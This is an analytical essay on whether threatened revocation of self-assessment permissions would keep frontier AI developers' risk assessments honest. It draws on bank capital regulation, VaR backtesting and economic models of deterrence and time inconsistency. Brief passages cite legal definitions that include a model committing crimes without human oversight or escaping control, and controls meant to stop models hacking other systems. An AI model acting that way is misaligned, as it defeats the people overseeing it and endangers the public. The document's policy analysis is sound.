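# Whether the threat of revocation deters optimistic AI risk assessment

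## How a regulator could rely on AI developers' own risk assessments and withdraw that reliance

Under a self-assessment permission, a regulator agrees to rely on a firm's own assessment of its risks instead of applying a default requirement, which is the stricter or standard rule for firms without the permission. Bank supervisors have granted such permissions since the 1990s. A regulator could also grant them to AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer with the permission would be exempt from some default requirements. If its assessments proved too favourable, the regulator would revoke the permission and apply those requirements again. The scheme would work only if the threat of revocation kept the assessments honest.

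Large developers already write risk assessments, and a California statute, SB 53, gives a fair idea of what goes into them. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, is *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires a large developer to publish a framework for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework also covers the developer's safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight,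 or a model's escape from control. The developer must publish a summary of its assessment and the results no later than the release of a new model.

Much of a risk assessment depends on judgement. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff choose the test questions, decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, decide what score counts as dangerous, and estimate how well the filters around the model will stop determined users. They could test briefly, choose a high danger threshold, trust the filters and report a low risk without stating anything false. The assessment would still be optimistic, meaning that it puts risk lower than the evidence available to the developer supports, whether by intent or through favourable choices of method.

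By default, a regulator might require every AI developer to wait for government tests before release, install a fixed set of safeguards, or sell only to vetted customers for the first few months. A developer permitted to rely on its own risk assessment can skip some of these requirements if it finds a low risk, so it sells earlier and spends less. The regulator also benefits because it doesn't have to repeat tests that the developer's staff know better how to run. But the developer both produces the assessment and profits from a favourable result, and the threat of revocation has to overcome this conflict of interest.

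### The bank arrangement

Bank regulators have faced this conflict for three decades over the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners so that they absorb losses first. Weber (2010) writes in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* that the requirement is meant to provide a buffer against unexpected losses and to act as a tax on riskier lines of business. Owners' money usually costs banks more than borrowed money, so they prefer a low requirement.

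Under the standard formula, the regulator sorts a bank's holdings into classes, fixes a percentage for each class and adds up the results. Two banks with the same holdings get the same answer. The formula is easy to check but rather crude, because it gives little credit for holdings whose gains and losses offset one another.

Alternatively, a bank can, with its supervisor's permission, set its capital requirement using its own risk model, called an internal model. According to Weber, finance grew so complex in the 1990s that regulators could no longer see the risks banks were running, so they turned to the banks' models for that information. The Basel Committee, through which national supervisors agree on international standards, allowed internal models for trading risks in 1996. A bank can hold less capital if its model shows less risk than the standard formula would assign, so the arrangement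 rewards understating risk as much as measuring it well.

Weber thinks the reform caused more problems than it solved, partly because it exposed regulators to capture, where an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. The same article lists a "benign big gun" that public authorities keep in reserve as one of the features of collaborative regulation. In banking, revoking the model permission is the natural candidate for that role.

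For trading risk, the main output of a bank's internal model is Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed, according to the model, on only a small stated share of days, usually 1%. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 1% level expects to lose more than that on two or three days in a 250-day trading year. A day when the loss exceeds the reported VaR is called an exception.

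Exceptions give supervisors a running check on the model. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the US version, in which each bank compares its results for the last 250 business days with the VaR it had estimated for each day. The bank calculates each day's result as if it had held the previous day's portfolio unchanged, and excludes fees and commissions, so gains from new trades cannot hide a bad forecast. The number of exceptions determines a multiplier. The bank's capital requirement for market risk is this multiplier times the sum of VaR and "stressed VaR" (the same measure with data from the most stressed market period), plus some further components.

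| Exceptions in the last 250 business days | Multiplier | Extra capital compared with the lowest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | none |
| 5 | 3.40 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 28% |
| 10 and above | 4.00 | 33% |

If a bank's VaR and stressed VaR add up to $150 million, this part of its requirement is $450 million at the lowest multiplier and $600 million at the highest. The new figure holds until the next quarter's results come in. The lowest multiplier is as high as 3 because regulators wanted a buffer for losses the model may miss.

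The table is lenient towards honest banks. A bank whose model is exactly right should see 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If bad days strike independently of one another, it has about an 11% chance of five or more and about three chances in 10,000 of ten or more. (Bad days tend to cluster, so the true odds are somewhat worse, and Abboud and colleagues point out that market shocks and data faults also produce exceptions.)

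The table makes a dishonest bank correct its understatement of risk but adds almost no punishment. Suppose that daily results follow a normal distribution and that a bank reports both VaR and stressed VaR 25% too low. Its losses will then exceed the reported VaR on about 4% of days, or ten days in 250, and its multiplier will rise to 4.00. Since 0.75 × 4.00 = 3.00, the bank ends up holding the same capital that an honest report would have required from the start. The lower steps give similar results. A bank whose VaR is about 12% too low can expect five exceptions, which raise its multiplier to 3.40, and 0.88 × 3.40 is again close to 3.00. In each case, the bank keeps whatever it saved before the exceptions accumulated.

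The table's multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so it does not fully correct for larger understatements of risk. A bank that reported half its true VaR could expect about 30 exceptions in 250 days, yet at a multiplier of 4.00 it would hold a third less capital than an honest competitor. US supervisors may order a bank to use a different multiplier, which helps, but withdrawing its permission to use its own model is a stronger remedy.

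Under the Basel standards, a bank that loses permission to use its own risk model keeps trading under the standard formula. In the United States, a supervisor who rescinds approval of a model sets a replacement capital requirement for the positions concerned. The bank's customers may not notice the change, but its owners must supply more capital or accept a smaller trading business.

### Revocation, restriction and shutdown

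Revocation, restriction and shutdown are different measures, though arguments about AI enforcement often treat them as one. Revocation ends the regulator's reliance on the developer's risk assessments, but the developer keeps operating under the default requirements. Restriction applies to a particular model, which the regulator may limit to certain customers or uses or order off the market, without affecting the developer's other models. Shutdown stops a service altogether.

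The difference matters most to people who have nothing to do with the assessment. If a hospital runs its record-keeping on a developer's current model, its software keeps working after a revocation, while the developer faces slower and costlier approval for its next model. A shutdown would certainly disrupt the hospital, and a restriction might, depending on the model and the terms. Much of the bank template's appeal is that a regulator should find it easier to impose a penalty that falls on the firm and spares its customers.

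Whether revocation stays this limited depends on the default requirements. If they forbid any model on the market that has not passed a government test, and the developer's existing models never took one, revocation takes those models offline and amounts to a shutdown. A regulator could avoid this by applying the default requirements only to new releases, or by giving developers time to comply. The opposite mistake is to set the default requirements so close to the terms of the permission that a developer loses nothing from revocation. If a legal system has no default requirements, there is no permission to revoke.

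### What the law allows in December 2026

US law roughly matches that last case. The European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and the federal arrangements of 2026 each lack a revocable self-assessment permission for frontier-model risks, though some contain parts of one.

The European Commission has the strongest formal power over models already on the market. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk after an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 101 backs these requests with fines. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the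 Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Restricting or withdrawing a model could amount to shutdown for a developer with only one important model. However, the Commission cannot withdraw permission to self-assess, because the Act grants no such permission. Article 55 instead requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk, and the Act has no stricter procedure for providers that do it badly.

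California's SB 53 relies on publication and fines. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must follow its own published framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption might well cover an optimistic assessment based on brief testing and a generous threshold, though it would not cover a lie. The statute creates no licence that the state could revoke. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and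 incident reporting.

One provision of SB 53 slightly resembles the bank arrangement. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute for the state's own, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal rule. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent, but the developer's own record has no bearing on that decision. A developer that breaks the substitute rule faces the ordinary fine and may still use the federal rule in place of the state's.

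The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to pure self-assessment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the document at length and goes through its "four layers of controls and audits":

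- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

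The accord sets no penalty for a company that neglects any of this. Its signatories conceded only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Missing these dates carries no legal consequence. The government relies on the companies' own controls and has reserved no way to stop doing so short of making new rules.

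The federal government also reviews some models before release. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one office both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party to catch its errors.

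The text of the order provides for voluntary government testing and gives the developer's own assessment no formal role. Practice may differ, since Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and the government has taken action against particular developers. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not check whether it sets any consequence for a poor or misleading assessment.

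### Proposals for revocable permission

The idea of a revocable permission predates these instruments. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Because a developer would need that licence to operate, losing it would be more like a shutdown than like a bank's return to the standard formula.

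California's SB 813 was at first closer to the bank template. Drafts from 2025 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and revoke the designation of any that proved unreliable, while developers of certified models gained some protection in lawsuits. Under that design, the threat of revocation applies to the certifier, which has less to gain from a favourable result than the developer does, although a certifier that wants repeat business still has some incentive to give one. The enacted version is milder. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, in effect from 1 January 2027. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability, and no developer has to undergo one.

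In November 2026 California's government published recommendations for a much stricter regime. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and acquire the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet. If it passed, California would have the default requirements that US law now lacks, and a legislature could then offer careful developers revocable permission to depart from some of them. The recommendations tend against such permission, since they would take standard-setting away from the companies.

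There are three reasons to doubt any version of the scheme. First, the regulator may depend on the developer it would have to punish, either for technical knowledge or for models that the government uses. Second, revocation may disrupt services that many people rely on, and the threat will have little effect on a developer that expects the regulator to avoid that disruption. Third, errors in an assessment may become apparent only years later, after the developer has benefited from its optimism.

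## Theory: when the threat of revocation makes an honest assessment pay

Economists usually analyse rule-breaking as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The offender keeps the gain, minus the punishment if convicted. On this view, criminals may have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

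A developer with a self-assessment permission makes a choice of this kind whenever it assesses a model. The choice depends on six quantities:

- g, the developer's gain from an optimistic assessment compared with an honest one;
- p, the chance that the regulator discovers the error;
- q, the chance that the regulator revokes the permission once it has discovered the error;
- L, the developer's loss from revocation;
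- T, the discovery lag, which is the number of years between the assessment and the moment its error becomes known to the regulator;
- b, the yearly discount factor, or what a dollar due in a year is worth to the developer today.

The threat of revocation deters a developer that cares only about expected money if

p × q × b^T × L > g

Becker's formula has a single probability, that of conviction, but the inequality needs separate probabilities for the regulator discovering an error and deciding to act on it.

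In an invented example, an optimistic assessment lets a developer release a model early and skip some safeguards, gaining $400 million. Revocation would cost the developer $2 billion, the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the error, and the yearly discount factor b is 0.8. That is steep discounting by ordinary corporate standards, though perhaps not in a market where models go out of date within a year. If revocation is certain once the error is discovered and there is no lag, the expected loss is $600 million, so q, the probability of revocation after discovery, must exceed 0.67 for an honest assessment to pay. A one-year lag reduces that expected loss to $480 million and raises the threshold for q to 0.83. Beyond about 1.8 years, the expected loss is smaller than the gain even if revocation is certain after discovery.

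In the inequality, doubling p has the same effect as doubling L. Becker shows that this holds only for a risk-neutral offender. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a heavier punishment, and one who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. A developer that has staked its future on being first to market may be closer to the offender who likes risk, in which case a huge penalty that the regulator rarely applies would deter it less than the inequality suggests.

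Becker also concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state should spend almost nothing on catching them and punish the few it catches very severely. This keeps the expected punishment the same and saves money on police. The advice doesn't apply to revocation, because the developer's possible loss is limited and because a regulator may be less willing to impose a more damaging punishment.

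### What the developer stands to lose

Making the permission more valuable does not reliably strengthen the threat, because g tends to rise along with L. Suppose that a finding of low risk saves the developer $400 million on each model, and that an honest assessment of the current model would forfeit this saving. An L of $2 billion then represents the savings on about five future models. If the regulator relaxes its demands so that each finding of low risk saves $800 million, g and L both double, so q must still exceed 0.67.

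The ratio of L to g rises if the developer expects to use the permission for longer. It also rises if the permission brings benefits that don't depend on the findings, such as quicker handling of applications, because these add to L without changing g. The ratio falls if the developer expects a new law to abolish the permission soon, or believes that its success depends on a single release.

Limited liability caps L, because a company's owners cannot lose more than their shares are worth. In the example, a start-up worth $1.2 billion could expect to lose at most $360 million, so no threat of revocation would deter it. The largest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, and for them the cap matters mainly in a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies insurance economics to frontier AI, discusses "judgment-proof" injurers, who lack the assets to compensate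 their victims fully. If a catastrophe has already bankrupted a developer, revocation can take nothing more from it. The paper's remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that prices the risk correctly charges for the expected loss through annual premiums, which the developer pays before any catastrophe happens.

### The regulator's choice

The developer has to guess q by working out what the regulator will want to do after discovering an error. By then the developer has already collected its gain, and revocation can only prevent harm from further reliance on the developer's assessments. The regulator will weigh that harm against the disadvantages of revocation.

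Part of the cost of revocation is disruption. Suppose the default requirements apply to models already on sale, so that revocation forces some of them offline for a time. The disruption costs between zero and $600 million, depending on how many customers rely on those models, with every value equally likely. The regulator's dependence on the developer adds $100 million. Revocation would avoid $300 million of harm. The regulator will therefore revoke only if the disruption costs less than $200 million, so q is one third.

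Before filing, the developer can calculate that its expected loss, even with no lag, is 0.3 × 0.33 × $2 billion, or about $200 million. The gain is $400 million, so it files the optimistic assessment.

The regulator would have done better to commit in advance to revocation. If the developer had known that discovery would certainly lead to revocation, it would have faced an expected loss of $600 million and filed an honest assessment. The regulator would then have had no reason to revoke, and there would have been no disruption. But the threat isn't credible, because when the time comes to revoke, the regulator usually doesn't want to.

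Other considerations could lower q further. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators mainly ask firms to set up suitable governance systems. These systems can reduce risk but never remove it, so a regulator finds it hard to justify a stringent penalty for an isolated failure. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance only needs to fix the problem for the future. A developer could reasonably conclude that its first optimistic assessment will lead only to a correction. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that terminating AI agents may be costly or impractical where it would cause large economic losses. The same applies to any revocation that takes agents out of service.

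Regulators may also be reluctant to revoke a permission because doing so would embarrass them. A regulator vouches for the developer's judgement when it grants a self-assessment permission, and it publicly admits that it misjudged when it revokes the permission. Banking theorists have suggested that supervisors sometimes go easy on weak banks to hide their own past mistakes.

### Why a sensible regulator ends up here

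*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the general account of this problem, which economists call time inconsistency. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses are there, however, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People who understand this build the houses, and the government then pays for the protection. If the government could credibly refuse to protect the houses, people would not build them and it would not need the dams and levees.

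Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it. But if governments always did this, there would be fewer inventions, so they set a patent term in advance and stick to it.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In a two-period version, the condition for the best possible plan includes a term for the effect of the second period's policy on what people do in the first period. The condition for a consistent policy leaves this term out, because by the second period people have already made their first-period choices.

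For an AI regulator, the missing term is the value of the honest assessments that developers file because they expect revocation. The regulator in the example weighed $300 million of harm against disruption and dependence, but gave no weight to deterrence. A regulator can do this without being short-sighted or corrupt. Kydland and Prescott stress that a consistent policymaker may take the whole future into account. But no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how people's expectations of them affect behaviour today.

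A blunt solution to the flood plain problem is a law against building there. The equivalent for AI is to grant no self-assessment permissions and apply the default requirements to everyone. That avoids the commitment problem but gives up whatever the regulator hoped to gain from the developers' knowledge.

### Many firms at once

*Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) studies a supervisor that faces many weak banks at the same time. The supervisor has identified the banks that are short of capital and asks their owners to put more in, but it cannot legally force them. If a bank's owners refuse, the supervisor can recapitalise the bank itself, on terms that dilute the owners and take away their control. This is called resolution. Alternatively, it can practise forbearance, which means choosing not to apply a penalty or intervention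 that its rules provide for, and hope that the bank survives.

Putting in capital costs the owners c, because the new money protects depositors (and whoever insures the deposits) against losses that the owners could otherwise have left to them. Resolution costs the owners c plus Δ, the value of control. Forbearance costs them nothing. Owners therefore comply if they think the chance of resolution is greater than c/(c + Δ). This is the deterrence inequality with g = c and L = c + Δ. It has no p or lag because the supervisor already knows which banks are weak.

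Each additional bank the supervisor resolves costs it more than the last, and so does each additional weak bank it leaves alone. The authors assume that, if all other banks complied, resolving a single holdout would cost the supervisor more than sparing it. Universal compliance therefore can't last, because each bank would see that it could safely hold out.

The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 weak banks, using invented numbers. Δ is three times c, so a bank complies if it believes the probability of resolution is above 25%.

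| Supervisor | Banks that raise capital | Banks resolved | Banks spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully committed to resolving every holdout | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat reluctant | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| More reluctant | 40 | 15 | 45 |

(For the somewhat reluctant supervisor, resolving a first bank costs 20 units more than sparing a first bank. For the more reluctant one the difference is 30. Both costs rise by one unit with each further bank.)

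The more reluctant supervisor resolves more banks than the tougher one and also spares more. In both cases, the number of banks holding out grows until the supervisor resolves one in four of them, which is 10 out of 40 for the tougher supervisor and 15 out of 60 for the reluctant one. The reluctant supervisor intervenes at that rate only when the number of holdouts is alarming. Martynova and colleagues compare it to an understaffed police force that has to enforce more because more people break the law.

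The number of revocations is therefore a poor measure of a regulator's toughness. A regulator may never revoke because the threat deters everyone or because it is unwilling to punish anyone, and frequent revocations may mean that the threat had already lost its credibility.

The outcome can be much worse if the supervisor has limited capacity. Suppose the somewhat reluctant supervisor has the staff and money to resolve at most 15 banks. If 60 banks comply, it resolves 10 of the other 40 as before, and the limit makes no difference. But if every bank expects the others to refuse, each sees only a 15% risk of being resolved. That is too small to make compliance worthwhile, so all 100 refuse and the supervisor spares 85 of them. Either outcome can sustain itself, but if the supervisor could resolve fewer than 10 banks, only the bad one could. Martynova and colleagues call this the "too-many-to-resolve"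 problem, and they show that costs that rise steeply enough with each resolution have the same effect as a hard limit.

An AI regulator would deal with a handful of large developers instead of 100 banks, but it could run into the same difficulty. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read each other's papers, so their assessments may well share a flaw. A regulator that found the flaw in all of them would have to revoke several permissions at once and slow releases across the industry. If the default requirements include government tests before release, each revocation would also give the government another developer's models to test. An office with only enough testers for one developer could not credibly threaten five with revocation.

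The comparison is limited because resolution takes control of a bank away from its owners, which is far more intrusive than revocation. The model also assumes that the supervisor knows exactly which banks are weak, but a regulator that relies on self-assessment lacks such knowledge.

### When only the firm knows the risk

A separate group of models deals with hidden risk. In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2015) considers a bank that knows which risk model is correct but may report a more favourable one to lower its capital requirement. The regulator later observes the bank's losses and can impose a penalty based on both the report and the losses.

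This works well if the competing models make clearly different predictions. Suppose losses have a 90% chance of staying low at a safe bank and a 60% chance at a risky one. The regulator lets a bank that reports itself safe keep $10 million if losses stay low and nothing otherwise. A bank that reports itself risky keeps $8 million either way. A safe bank expects $9 million from telling the truth, which is more than the $8 million it would get by reporting itself risky. A risky bank expects only $6 million from reporting itself safe, so it also does better by telling the truth. Colliard proves that a regulator can design such penalties for a range of models without paying banks extra for their honesty.

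The method fails if the models differ only in the probability they assign to extreme losses. They all make the same predictions about ordinary losses, so the regulator learns nothing from observing those. A bank that understated its risk also holds too little capital, so an extreme loss that would reveal the understatement pushes the bank into default, where limited liability protects its owners from any penalty.

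Catastrophic AI risk looks a lot like this. Suppose an honest assessment puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and an optimistic one puts it at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% under the honest figure and 99.9% under the optimistic one, so they hardly help the regulator tell which figure is right. A bank's trading model, by comparison, makes 250 checkable predictions a year. Unlike the regulator in Colliard's model, an AI regulator can repeat the developer's tests instead of waiting for losses. For rare catastrophes, nearly all of p has to come from such checks.

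Colliard considers several ways to get banks to report risk honestly. The regulator could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let the others fail. If rescues are ruled out, it could require so much capital that even a bank that reported low risk would survive long enough to face a penalty, or it could reward banks for cautious reports. An AI regulator might offer a similar reward by giving developers that report high risk quicker access to government testing.

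If a regulator cannot use penalties, Colliard recommends making the capital requirement respond less to the bank's report, which lowers g in the inequality. If the developer in the example gained only $150 million from its optimism, q would need to exceed 0.25 with no lag and 0.31 with a one-year lag. A regulator that revokes in one case out of three would then be just about credible enough. The drawback is that a developer whose models really are safe gets less credit for it. An earlier version of the paper, *Rational blinders*, concludes that honesty becomes harder to secure the more finely regulators use banks' models to set capital. It also warns that tightening capital requirements without addressing the incentive to misreport can spread optimistic models, because banks then gain more by getting round the rules.

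*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) derives an exact condition for truthful reporting. A bank makes an investment that may fail, reports the probability of failure, and pays a penalty if the investment fails. Reporting a lower risk reduces the capital the bank needs but raises the penalty. A risk-neutral bank reports truthfully when the capital cost it saves by slightly understating the risk equals the probability of failure times the resulting increase in the penalty.

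For rare failures, the required penalty becomes prohibitively large. If shading the report saves $1 million and the investment fails 10% of the time, the penalty must rise by $10 million. At a 1% chance of failure it must rise by $100 million, and at 0.1% by $1 billion. Sizova's model also includes limited liability, under which the expected penalty can't exceed the part of the investment that deposits finance. A more risk-averse bank needs a smaller penalty, but a regulator can only guess how risk-averse a bank is. Sizova's data suggest that the Basel penalties are set for banks more cautious than real ones.

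### Monitoring and wilful ignorance

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows that a higher p can also backfire, because the bank decides how much to find out. In the paper's numerical example, a bank can invest $1 in a project that returns $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success depends on which of four equally likely states the world is in.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
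|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Net gain to society | –$0.80 | –$0.20 | –$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Net gain to the bank's owners | –$0.17 | $0.22 | –$0.08 | $0.60 |

The owners' figures are higher in the first three states because creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails. In state 2 this is enough to make a bad project attractive to the owners.

The bank can carry out a detailed analysis that identifies the state, a crude analysis that only separates state 1 from the rest, or both. In the first case, the regulator sees everything the bank produces. After a detailed analysis, it would allow the investment only in state 4, and the owners could expect a gain of $0.15. After a crude analysis, it would allow the investment in states 2, 3 and 4, because the investment is worthwhile on average across those states, and the owners could expect $0.185. The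 bank therefore carries out only the crude analysis, and society's expected gain is $0.05.

Now suppose the regulator doesn't monitor the bank. The bank shows it the crude analysis, gets its approval, and privately uses the detailed analysis to avoid state 3, where its owners would lose. Society's expected gain rises to $0.10, so society does better without monitoring. If the bank has less debt, its owners bear more of any loss. In a second version, with debt of $0.80 instead of $1, the bank finds the detailed analysis worthwhile even under full monitoring, and society gains $0.15.

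In the general model, full monitoring is best for banks that value good information highly and for banks that value it so little that they would investigate only under very light monitoring. For banks in between, the regulator should monitor somewhat less than fully.

Leitner and Yilmaz discuss penalties more informally. A penalty on every failed project encourages a bank to investigate, though it may deter the bank from some good projects. A penalty only for projects that the bank knew to be bad avoids that drawback, but it can lead the bank to find out less, since its own analysis could be used as evidence against it.

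That second penalty is close to the natural rule for AI, which would punish a developer for contradicting its own evidence. A developer that never tested whether its model could help build a weapon has little evidence to contradict, so it could escape the penalty. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith has the same problem. A regulator could require a minimum set of tests. It could also publish good tests of its own, since Leitner and Yilmaz find that a bank produces more information when the public models are more informative.

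All these models assume that the regulator does what it announced. In Colliard's model, the regulator fixes its penalties in advance, and in Leitner and Yilmaz's, it commits to a level of monitoring. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) works out when a rule could in principle exclude non-compliant AI providers without excluding compliant ones. It cautions that such a framework might lend support to regulations whose real bottleneck is political or institutional, which is represented by q in the inequality.

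### How a regulator could make its threat credible

The problem becomes smaller if revocation leaves the developer's services running. Becker points out that a fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money, whereas imprisonment usually costs society more than it costs the prisoner. Revocation can be closer to a fine if the default requirements apply only to future models. Suppose this lowers the highest possible cost of disruption in the example from $600 million to $220 million. The regulator still revokes whenever disruption costs less than $200 million, which is now about 91% of cases.

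A gentler revocation also costs the developer less, since the developer keeps its current sales. At a q of 0.91, L must exceed about $1.47 billion if the regulator discovers errors at once and $1.83 billion if discovery takes a year. The regulator could therefore spare the developer about a quarter of the original $2 billion in the first case, but only about 8% in the second.

A regulator could go further and revoke the permission for only one type of risk. If a developer had understated the danger of biological weapons, the regulator would stop relying on its biological assessments but continue to accept those on cyberattacks. It would keep most of the developer's cooperation and would have less to fear from revoking. Losing the permission might still hurt the developer, because if a new model needs clearance for every type of risk before release, waiting for a government test of one type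 may delay it almost as much as waiting for all of them. But if work on other risks takes up most of the release schedule, L may fall below the $1.33 billion that even certain and immediate revocation requires.

Martynova and colleagues offer another reason to narrow the threat. By their formulas, if the somewhat reluctant supervisor threatens only 80 of the 100 weak banks, all 80 comply, so it resolves none and leaves the other 20 alone. Only 60 complied when it threatened all 100. The supervisor is willing to act against any holdout among the 80 because it has already given up on the other 20. They suggest this may be why supervisors announce priorities for the coming period. An AI regulator could announce that it will concentrate on biological assessments this year, though it would have to expect less care with the rest.

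Reputation may also keep a threat credible. Suppose that revoking in a particular case costs the regulator $200 million more than it saves, but that letting the developer off would lead every developer to expect the same. If honest assessments are worth $90 million a year and the regulator uses an annual discount factor of 0.8, their future value is $360 million, so it should revoke. A director who will leave in two years and cares only about results until then would count about $130 million and let the developer off. Reputation then fails to supply the mechanism that Kydland and Prescott found missing. Building a reputation also takes regular cases with outcomes that others can see, and a regulator with five developers and a serious error every few years would have few of them.

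Customers might help the regulator. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game between users, developers and regulators in which an unsafe developer suffers a penalty only if the regulator enforces the rules. In one version, users know the regulator's reputation and use it to decide whether to trust an AI system. If real customers did the same, careful developers would have a reason to want a strict regulator.

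The regulator could also limit its own discretion. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the Basel III bank rules to propose buffer metrics for AI systems that developers use internally. The metrics include computing power at risk, hours of adversarial testing, and a score for how robustly the system is aligned. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, and the proposal also includes "pre-committed off-ramps". An automatic trigger gives the regulator no chance to weigh the disruption and back down. But if the developer supplies the measurements, it has the same reason to shade them as it had to shade the assessment. A legislature can also suspend a trigger that threatens to do too much damage.

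Martynova and colleagues recommend that bank supervisors have political independence, a clear mandate to prevent future damage, and enough money and staff to back their threats. An AI regulator would also need staff to test models without the developer's help. It would then depend on the developer less, and p would rise together with q.

### Sincere overconfidence

The argument so far applies to a developer that knows or suspects its assessment is too favourable. Staff who sincerely believe their assessment think there is no error for the regulator to discover. They therefore put p close to zero, and a larger L does not change what they report. The threat of revocation can help only if it makes them look harder for their own mistakes.

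The threat of revocation may give an honest developer little reason to check its assessment. Suppose that the staff see a 5% chance that the assessment is badly wrong, and that a thorough check would settle the matter. Revocation leaves services running, so q is 0.91, but L is still $2 billion and the lag is one year. If the assessment is wrong and nobody checks, the developer gains $400 million and faces an expected loss of about $436 million. If it checks, it corrects the assessment and avoids both the gain and the loss, which saves it $36 million. At a 5% chance of error, the check is worth about $1.8 million. A threat only just strong enough to deter a liar therefore gives an honest but overconfident developer hardly any reason to check. If L were $4 billion, the same check would be worth about $24 million.

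This calculation assumes that the regulator punishes honest errors as severely as deliberate ones. If it revoked only for deliberate understatement, an overconfident developer would be better off not checking. In one case out of 20, the check would reveal an error and oblige the developer to give up $400 million, even though it would not have been penalized for that error if it hadn't checked. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $20 million to avoid checking. A regulator that wants developers to look for their own mistakes has to punish some honest mistakes, which many people will find unfair and which may make the regulator more reluctant to revoke.

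Colliard suggests a way to use data to distinguish honest modelling mistakes from deliberate understatement of risk. Honest mistakes should not depend on banks' incentives. If banks understate risk deliberately, more of them should choose optimistic models when demand for loans rises or capital rules tighten, because a low risk estimate is then worth more to them.

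## Bank data: did banks report risk honestly when they could lose their permission?

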